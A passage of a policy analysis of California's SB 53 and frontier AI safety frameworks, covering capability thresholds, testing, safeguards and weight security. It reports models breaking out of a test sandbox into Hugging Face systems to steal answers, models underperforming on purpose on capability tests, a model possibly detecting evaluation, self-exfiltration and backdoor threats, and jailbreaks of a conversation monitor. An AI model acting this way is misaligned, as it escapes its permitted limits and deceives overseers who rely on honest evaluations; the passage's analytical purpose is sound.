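The developer then needs a measurable indicator, such as a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Suppose experts judge that a model scoring 60 percent would add the 0.5 expected deaths, and one scoring 40 percent would add 0.1. A trigger at 40 percent would match the tolerance exactly but leave no room for error. If testers might underestimate the model by 5 points, and it might gain another 5 before the next test, the trigger should be 30 percent. Google DeepMind builds in such a margin with "alert thresholds," which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

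Real estimates are much less certain. The baseline is especially weak for biological attacks, because modern history has almost no successful sophisticated attacks to count. The link between a test score and an attacker's chance of success rests on expert judgment, as does much of any claim that safeguards remove 80 percent of the added risk, since attackers keep looking for ways around them. If the true added risk were ten times higher, at 5 expected deaths a year, safeguards would have to remove 98 percent of it, but if it were ten times lower, the model would be within the tolerance with no safeguards.

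Better data would narrow those estimates but wouldn't settle the tolerance, which is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. Under an expected-harm tolerance, an added 0.05 percent chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as an added 0.0005 percent chance of 100,000 deaths. A legislature that considers the larger disaster worse could set a stricter tolerance for it. Any legislature would also have to decide whether the tolerance applies to each model or to the whole industry, because ten developers that each add 0.1 expected deaths could together add 1.

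### The thresholds developers use now

Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared how the three leading US developers word their capability thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The table paraphrases that wording, with Anthropic's updated to match the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The OpenAI column comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Ability | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
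|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Can replace scarce world-class experts, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human help | No separate level |
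| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Produces a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has sped up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

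OpenAI has two capability levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" for those that could create unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment.

The thresholds for known weapons are the most similar, but the companies still reached different conclusions about their models. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that year, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model qualified. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its level. Without a common test, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini was less capable in biology or Google's threshold is harder to reach.

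A developer can change its own threshold, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new weapons. Until May 2026, it applied to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that many models already did this if the wording was taken "at face value," but argued that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. A month later it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern," according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. The new wording is more specific and may well be better, but Anthropic adopted it after acknowledging that its own model met the old threshold on a literal reading.

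Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the separate Frontier Compliance Framework it publishes to meet SB 53 includes them in its tiers of model capability. Anterola and colleagues' conclusion that Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold is therefore true only of the voluntary policy. The two documents also cover different harms. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. A threshold set for harm on that scale could miss a model that helps someone kill 200 people, which would count as catastrophic under SB 53.

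OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical, the higher of its cyber capability levels.

The AI research thresholds depend most on the developer's own judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold then in force, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." By July, the company had made the doubling test harder to meet. AI progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate the company observed before AI contributed significantly to the research.

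### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, proposed that all developers share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it, while remaining free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they started from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They estimated this for each type of attack with and without AI and added up the differences. They then adjusted the total for how the developer releases the model. Public access through an online interface counts as 1. Publishing the weights counts as 2, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

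**Cyberattacks.** The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this among ten types of attack. One covers ransomware attacks on large companies and takeovers of their networks, with an assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 percent success rate and a cost of $4 million per success, for a total of $100 billion. They assumed that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10 percent more attempts, of which 60 percent would succeed:

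5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten types, the added harm under public access came to $67.9 billion a year. It was $39.3 billion with safety filters, about $320 million if only vetted users had access, and under $10 million if the model stayed inside the company. To bring the harm under public access below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its original level.

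Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are illustrative. They chose the numbers for the ten attack types to add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for how much each form of restricted access reduces exposure. They also compare a year's losses from many small incidents with SB 53's $1 billion benchmark, which applies to a single incident. They assume that AI gives defenders no help, but even if better defenses canceled 75 percent of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would still be $30.7 billion.

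A bigger problem is that the estimate doesn't help set the threshold. By the same method, a model that had never completed the test attack described below would still add $49.9 billion a year, nearly 50 times the benchmark. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed limit with test results instead.

The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each attempt would have a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero. The rule fixes the budget because, in earlier research, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. No model had completed the attack before 2026. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

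The proposal requires the lower limit of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky success from deciding the result. It doesn't, because under the proposal's method a single success always puts the lower limit above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A drafter who wants more evidence would need to require a lower limit above a figure such as 1 percent, which would take two successes in ten attempts.

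Ten attempts are also too few to reliably detect a rare ability. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With 60 attempts, that chance rises to about 95 percent. A statute or regulation should therefore set the number of attempts as well as the budget.

The leading models had already crossed this lowest limit when the proposal appeared, so a standard written now most needs triggers for higher levels of capability. Anterola and colleagues described such levels for models that find new software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets without help. To test the first ability, they suggested a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, but they did not suggest a score that would trigger safeguards.

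**Biological weapons.** The same method produced no usable limit for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divided an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, delivering it, and avoiding detection. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attacker who has more than one way to complete a stage is more likely to succeed at it. For example, if there are two independent ways to acquire a pathogen, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent.

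The evidence covers some stages of an attack much better than others. On a virology troubleshooting test, leading models score about 52 percent, while experts average about 22 percent. But no test is at once hard enough for current models, validated across the field and broad enough to cover a whole attack. The closest are trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's written protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's signal level of 2. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so the differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

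Anterola and colleagues could therefore describe only a possible future limit. Experts would estimate the model's effect at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect the uncertainty. The limit might apply if the attacker's chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the results. The gains would have to come mainly from acquiring, preparing and delivering the pathogen, because Anterola and colleagues think better planning makes little difference while those physical stages remain difficult.

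Their own formula doesn't support that restriction. Suppose a model raises the chance of successful planning from 0.3 to 0.9, while the chance of completing all the other stages is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance rises from 0.0003 to 0.0009, and expected harm triples with it. Difficult physical stages keep the total risk low, but they don't cancel out the model's contribution.

**AI research.** Anterola and colleagues looked for a limit on automated AI research that the developers had already implicitly accepted, rather than estimating harm, since nothing like it has happened before. Anthropic's doubling would produce two years of progress in one, a gain of one year. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's fivefold speedup would produce 15 months of progress in that time, also a gain of one year. The proposed limit is progress within a company at five times the earlier trend for at least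 three months.

Anterola and colleagues measured progress with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. Scores therefore rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is below the limit. The result is approximate because Anthropic calculated the scores with its own selection of benchmarks, and Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart.

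A fivefold limit can miss a large acceleration. If progress ran at three times the trend for a year, a company would gain two extra years of progress without reaching the limit, twice as much as either company's threshold implies. A better rule would count the extra progress and apply once a company had gained one extra year within any 12 months. By that measure, Mythos Preview's 134 days produced a little over seven extra months. Either rule would detect an acceleration only after it had happened, and neither could show whether AI or more computing power had caused it.

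### Who should set the thresholds

The main argument for letting developers choose their own thresholds is that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology, which is also the main argument for starting with disclosure. Anthropic has argued for rules that make safety practices public without locking in technical approaches that may stop making sense. Leading models now score about 93 percent on one well-known set of hacking challenges, so a statute that relied on it would no longer distinguish between those models. Nobody yet has a test for biological weapons capability that could support a legal limit. A badly chosen limit could require safeguards on harmless models or, worse, allow dangerous ones to be certified as safe.

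The case for government starts with what developers have done with this freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. (The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.)

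Thresholds can be worded more precisely. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the research organization METR offers as an illustration and not a recommendation, sets a cyber threshold at the point where a model can solve half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

Competition gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also suggests that the best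 solution is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. A common legal minimum would address this competitive pressure, because every developer would know that its competitors had to meet it too.

A legal minimum could lead stricter companies to relax their thresholds to match it, as defenders of developer-set thresholds can argue. But the current law already discourages strict promises, and a minimum would at least limit how much a company gains from a weak promise. The concern about outdated tests is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, which are slow to amend, but a weaker reason to stop an agency from choosing the tests and replacing them as models improve.

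Under Anthropic's June proposal, an independent evaluator would assess each developer's risks, and a government agency could act if the evaluator or the developer's own assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. To limit the agency's discretion, the proposal would not let it act on its own assessment of the risk. This standard avoids a fixed number, but "significant" is no more precise than SB 53's "material," and two evaluators could set the threshold at very different levels of risk.

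The strongest arrangement would assign each decision to whoever is best placed to make it. Developers know more than legislators about testing models, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. A legislature could set the risk tolerance and name the scenarios, and an agency could choose the tests and trigger levels after hearing from developers and outside experts. For cyberattacks and AI research, the agency could start with corrected versions of the proposed limits. For biological weapons, where the agency has no adequate test, the law could require safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI took this approach voluntarily when they applied their biological thresholds to Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 as a precaution.

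## Specifying the tests and safeguards a developer must apply

A capability threshold protects people only if someone tests the model against it and acts on the result. A standard must therefore specify how developers test, which safeguards each result requires, and how well those safeguards have to work. SB 53 leaves nearly all of this to the framework that each large frontier developer writes for itself.

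### What a framework must contain

SB 53's main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, and the developer makes the important decisions about each one.

| Subject | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
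| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
| 3. Safeguards based on the results of those tests | Which ones to apply, and how far they must lower the risk |
| 4. Review of results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | What result would stop the release |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether to hire any, and what they may see |
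| 6. Updates to the framework | What prompts an update, and when a modified model needs a new transparency report |
| 7. Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | How to find them and what to do |
| 9. Internal governance | Who has authority, and whether anyone can overrule them |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | Which uses to check, and how |

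A company could describe its approach to the third subject by writing that it "applies safeguards in proportion to the risk." It would then have to comply with that sentence, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach, because almost any safeguard is in proportion to some estimate of the risk. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" would probably rule out so short an answer, but it wouldn't stop a company from describing weak safeguards at length.

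### What a transparency report must contain

The transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output (such as text or images), intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

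The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before people start using it. The developer can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public version.

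### How precise the companies' frameworks are

Whether this freedom is a problem depends on what companies do with it. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, scoring each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8.

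They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful for a drafter. A law requiring every developer to match the best existing promise on each point would triple the median score, and at least one company has already judged each of those promises practical enough to publish.

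Some gaps were common to all or most of the companies:

- No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that it didn't already know about.
- No company set a measurable level for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.
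- Plans for keeping control of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, had a median score of 6 percent.
- Seven of the 12 frameworks didn't mention internal audits of risk management at all.

The grades measure whether a commitment exists, so a company could score well by promising a bad test. They also involve judgment. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write the framework of the Emirati firm G42, which came third.

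The bigger limitation is that SB 53 may not enforce some of the best-scoring documents. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in May 2025. Anthropic later designated its separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause from the older policy. OpenAI similarly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

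Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic's compliance document contains much less than its voluntary policy and lists risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies' broken promises, but a company that can be fined for breaking only one of two documents does have good reason to put its specific promises in the other. A legislature could make every published safety promise binding, though companies would then publish fewer of them. Setting minimum contents for the compliance document would work better, because a company couldn't escape those requirements by moving its promises elsewhere.

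### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

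OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out each threshold in a table, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment," with no further condition. The risk column gives a reason to want this protection: a model that can break into systems might get around OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

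The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not putting the misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI had already added a note to the system card calling the framework's wording "ambiguous." It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

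But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't show that the model lacked this capability, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and said this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's description suggests that the safeguards were not in place, so the case depends on whether the framework's condition for requiring them applied.

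The critics have the better reading of the text, because the condition isn't in the list of requirements, which is where a reader would look for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, also lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, though with the word "probably." Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. OpenAI's best argument is about the requirement's purpose. The only reason the framework gives for it is a danger that depends on autonomy, so applying it to a model without autonomy makes little sense.

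SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about its compliance unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so an honest misreading might excuse OpenAI for stating that it had followed its framework, but not for leaving out a safeguard the framework required. A court would also have had to decide whether the Preparedness Framework counted as the company's framework under SB 53 in February, three months before OpenAI published the document it now uses for that purpose.

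The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the allegation appears to have followed. The office did act on a later case. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to their test. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement concerns that incident and the department's wider monitoring of the industry.

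That incident exposed a second unclear condition. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt development of a model that reaches "Critical" cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said in Nolan's July 2026 report for Fortune that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold. He conceded that "all severity levels" left room for argument because it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough.

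The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording would let the company resume work once it had written the standard, before building any safeguards that met it, although the framework's introduction separately requires safeguards during development.

In September, the Midas Project made a further allegation, which is much easier to check because anyone can read the OpenAI system cards it concerns. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. But the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance, and described the Preparedness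 Framework as the foundation of its approach. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of assessments made under its legal framework. No regulator or court has ruled on the allegation.

### Writing conditions that work

A drafter can avoid OpenAI's problem by putting the condition inside the requirement and saying who has to prove it. For example, a rule could require misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability "unless a designated test shows that it lacks long-range autonomy." If no adequate test exists, the safeguards would apply. This would sometimes require unnecessary safeguards for a harmless model, but it would also give the developer a reason to build the missing test, whereas under OpenAI's reading the lack of a good test worked in the company's favor.

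The law should also require a developer to settle what its framework means before releasing a model. SB 53 already requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days of making it. A clarification that removes a safeguard from an upcoming model has the same effect as a change, so a stronger law would require the developer to publish it some weeks before the release.

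An exact numerical limit is not enough if a company can argue about when it applies. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### What a stronger standard would specify

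The choice of tests can determine the result. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, but none of the tasks in a different test of multistage attacks run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI published both results in its system card, but a company that wanted to report a low risk could have run only the second test. An agency should therefore name a set of tests for each listed harm, and developers should have to report every result.

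The law also needs to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. A test that stopped after an hour would have missed this. Testers should have at least the time, tools and number of attempts available to a serious attacker.

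Refusals can also distort the results. If a model declines to answer a question about pathogens, the tester doesn't learn whether it knew the answer. OpenAI counts such refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and a statute could require the same. A model may also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology. In such cases, OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do, which would also be a sensible legal rule.

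Testing a model once before release isn't enough, because users find better tools and methods, and developers keep improving the model. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic set retesting intervals in both time and added training compute. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to retest every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven companies made almost no commitment to a schedule.

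Standards must also specify exactly when a developer has to retest a model. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance," but according to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied. Google later added that it had done more safety evaluations, but it didn't publish them at the time. A rule requiring new published results after, say, a 10-point gain on any of several named benchmarks would have removed the ambiguity about whether the update required them.

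Each test result should determine which safeguards the developer must apply. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, restricted or banned suspicious accounts, and made heavy users of risky cyber features verify their identity. A law could require this combination at one level of capability and limit access to vetted users at the next. It should let a developer substitute another safeguard that passes the same test. Otherwise developers would have to keep using today's methods even after better ones exist.

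Regulators can learn little from a list of safeguards about whether they work. Testers hired to attack OpenAI's conversation monitor spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that worked on all six forbidden requests in the test, and found six universal jailbreaks. In another 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak that used a single message.

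OpenAI concluded that the jailbreaks its testers had found did not justify delaying the release, because the monitor was only one layer of protection. That may have been right, but OpenAI had not published a failure rate above which it would delay, so it could have used the same findings to support either decision. A standard needs to set the maximum acceptable failure rate before anyone sees the test results.

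It should also apply the pass mark to the whole system. OpenAI's monitor works in two stages: a quick filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model judges whether they are dangerous. The filter catches at least 90 percent of the relevant content, and the second model caught 88.8 percent of dangerous responses in a deliberately difficult test. If both rates held for the same traffic and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch:

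0.90 × 0.888 = about 80 percent

Either figure alone overstates how well the monitor works. The other safeguards might stop some of the remaining 20 percent, but only a test of the complete system would show how much.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Stelling and colleagues point out that the leaders can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse a decision. A law could require a named executive to sign the decision and answer the group's objections in writing. But no executive should be able to waive a failed mandatory test, since the people deciding also benefit from selling the model.

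### A weak clause and a testable one

The difference is easiest to see in two versions of the same duty. A weak version might read:

> A large frontier developer shall conduct appropriate testing of a frontier model and implement reasonable safeguards before deployment.

A testable version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, might read:

> If a frontier model reaches the designated score on a designated cyberattack test, a large frontier developer must not deploy it until an independent evaluator has tested its complete safeguards. The evaluator must choose 100 prohibited requests that the developer has not seen and make 200 attempts at each, using the most effective methods it can find. The developer may deploy the model only if the evaluator succeeds on five or fewer requests. The result expires after six months, or when the developer materially changes the model or its safeguards.

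The parties could spend years arguing over what "appropriate" and "reasonable" mean in the first version. The second gives them a number to start from, though they could still argue about whether the evaluator was competent or a change was material.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 200 attempts on 77.8 percent of the requests it tried. A safeguard with that result would clearly fail the sample clause. If all the requests were equally difficult and the attempts independent, though, the chance of success on any one attempt would be:

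1 − (1 − 0.778)^(1/200) = about 0.75 percent

Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent as an example of a measurable safeguard threshold. The same safeguard would pass if success were counted per attempt, but the 77.8 percent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

The number of test requests also matters. Suppose the safeguards fail on 10 percent of all prohibited requests, twice the allowed rate. In a test of 20 requests that allows one failure, they would still have a 39 percent chance of passing. In a test of 100 requests that allows five failures, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

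Unlike the vague clause, the testable one covers only the danger its drafters thought of, so a developer could pass while ignoring signs of some other risk. A statute should therefore keep a general duty of reasonable care and add measurable minimum requirements for the risks that evaluators know how to test.

### Whether technical rules go out of date

The usual objection to this much detail is that the law can't keep up with AI. Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message for SB 1047, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." OpenAI's tests support this concern. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the company introduced a new simulated network test, replaced its set of hacking challenges, and expanded the simulations three times. A statute that copied the April 2025 tests would have been out of date by that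 summer.

The sample clause would go out of date more slowly because it doesn't name a test. The legislature would set the required outcome (prohibited requests rarely succeed) and the required evidence (a result before release, from an independent evaluator, after a set number of attempts). As with capability thresholds, an agency would choose the tests and replace them as models and attacks changed. Gallagher compares this to financial reporting, where an expert board writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies don't write the rules for their own audits.

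California doesn't yet have a mechanism for replacing outdated tests. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) presents the state's annual review as SB 53's way of adapting to new technology, but that review concerns which models and developers the law covers. It would not replace an outdated test even if the legislature adopted every recommendation.

Some of the fixed parts would need updating too. Two hundred attempts may be a demanding test when the attacker is human, but software can make thousands overnight, so the agency should be able to raise the number. A more serious problem is that newer models are becoming harder to evaluate and monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An agency can replace a test that has become too easy, but it may have no replacement for one that models have learned to recognize. In that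 case, as with biological weapons, the law should require the safeguards by default until someone develops a test that works.

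## Specifying security for model weights and development systems

Tests and safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. Refusal training changes the weights, so a thief who has them can train the refusals away. Usage monitoring, account bans and identity checks don't work on a copy running elsewhere. Nobody could recall a model once it had been widely redistributed, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

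A thief also avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens budgeted for one attempt at the simulated network attack described earlier would cost a thief under $500.

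### Who might steal or alter a model

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. Criminals might sell the weights or demand a ransom for them. Insiders may not need to break in, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they were a significant risk. States have the most resources, and eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for attackers as capable as states.

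The model itself could also be a threat. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider.

Altering the weights can do as much harm as copying them. An insider could remove a model's refusals before release or plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). Customers would then use the altered model without knowing it.

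The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND cited leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and counted at least one as a leading model that was permanently out of its developer's control. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because most advanced intruders go undetected for years.

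### What SB 53 leaves open

California covers all this in one line, which requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe cybersecurity practices meant to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external ..."

The word "unreleased" is ambiguous when a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights private. The natural reading is that the security duty continues, because the weights haven't been released. But the company could argue that the duty ended when the model launched, which is also when it began copying the weights to many more servers. A drafter could prevent that argument by writing "model weights that the developer has not made public."

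The duty also leaves out training code and research methods, which could help a rival build an equivalent model. These are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. A law can require security for code and training systems, though it can't secure what researchers know. Securing the code and systems also helps protect the weights, because someone who tampers with the training code or data can alter a model without touching the finished file.

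SB 53 does not specify which attackers a developer's security practices must stop. SB 1047 would have required protection against sophisticated, well-funded attackers, but a framework under SB 53 could describe only basic measures such as passwords and locked doors. Developers also do not have to prove that their practices work.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a fuller duty that would cover the whole development environment. Developers would have to hire people to try to break in, then tell a government agency what kinds of weakness those people found and whether the company had fixed them. The proposal still doesn't set a level of security. It calls for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise," which each developer could judge differently.

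### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scheme defines each level of security by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
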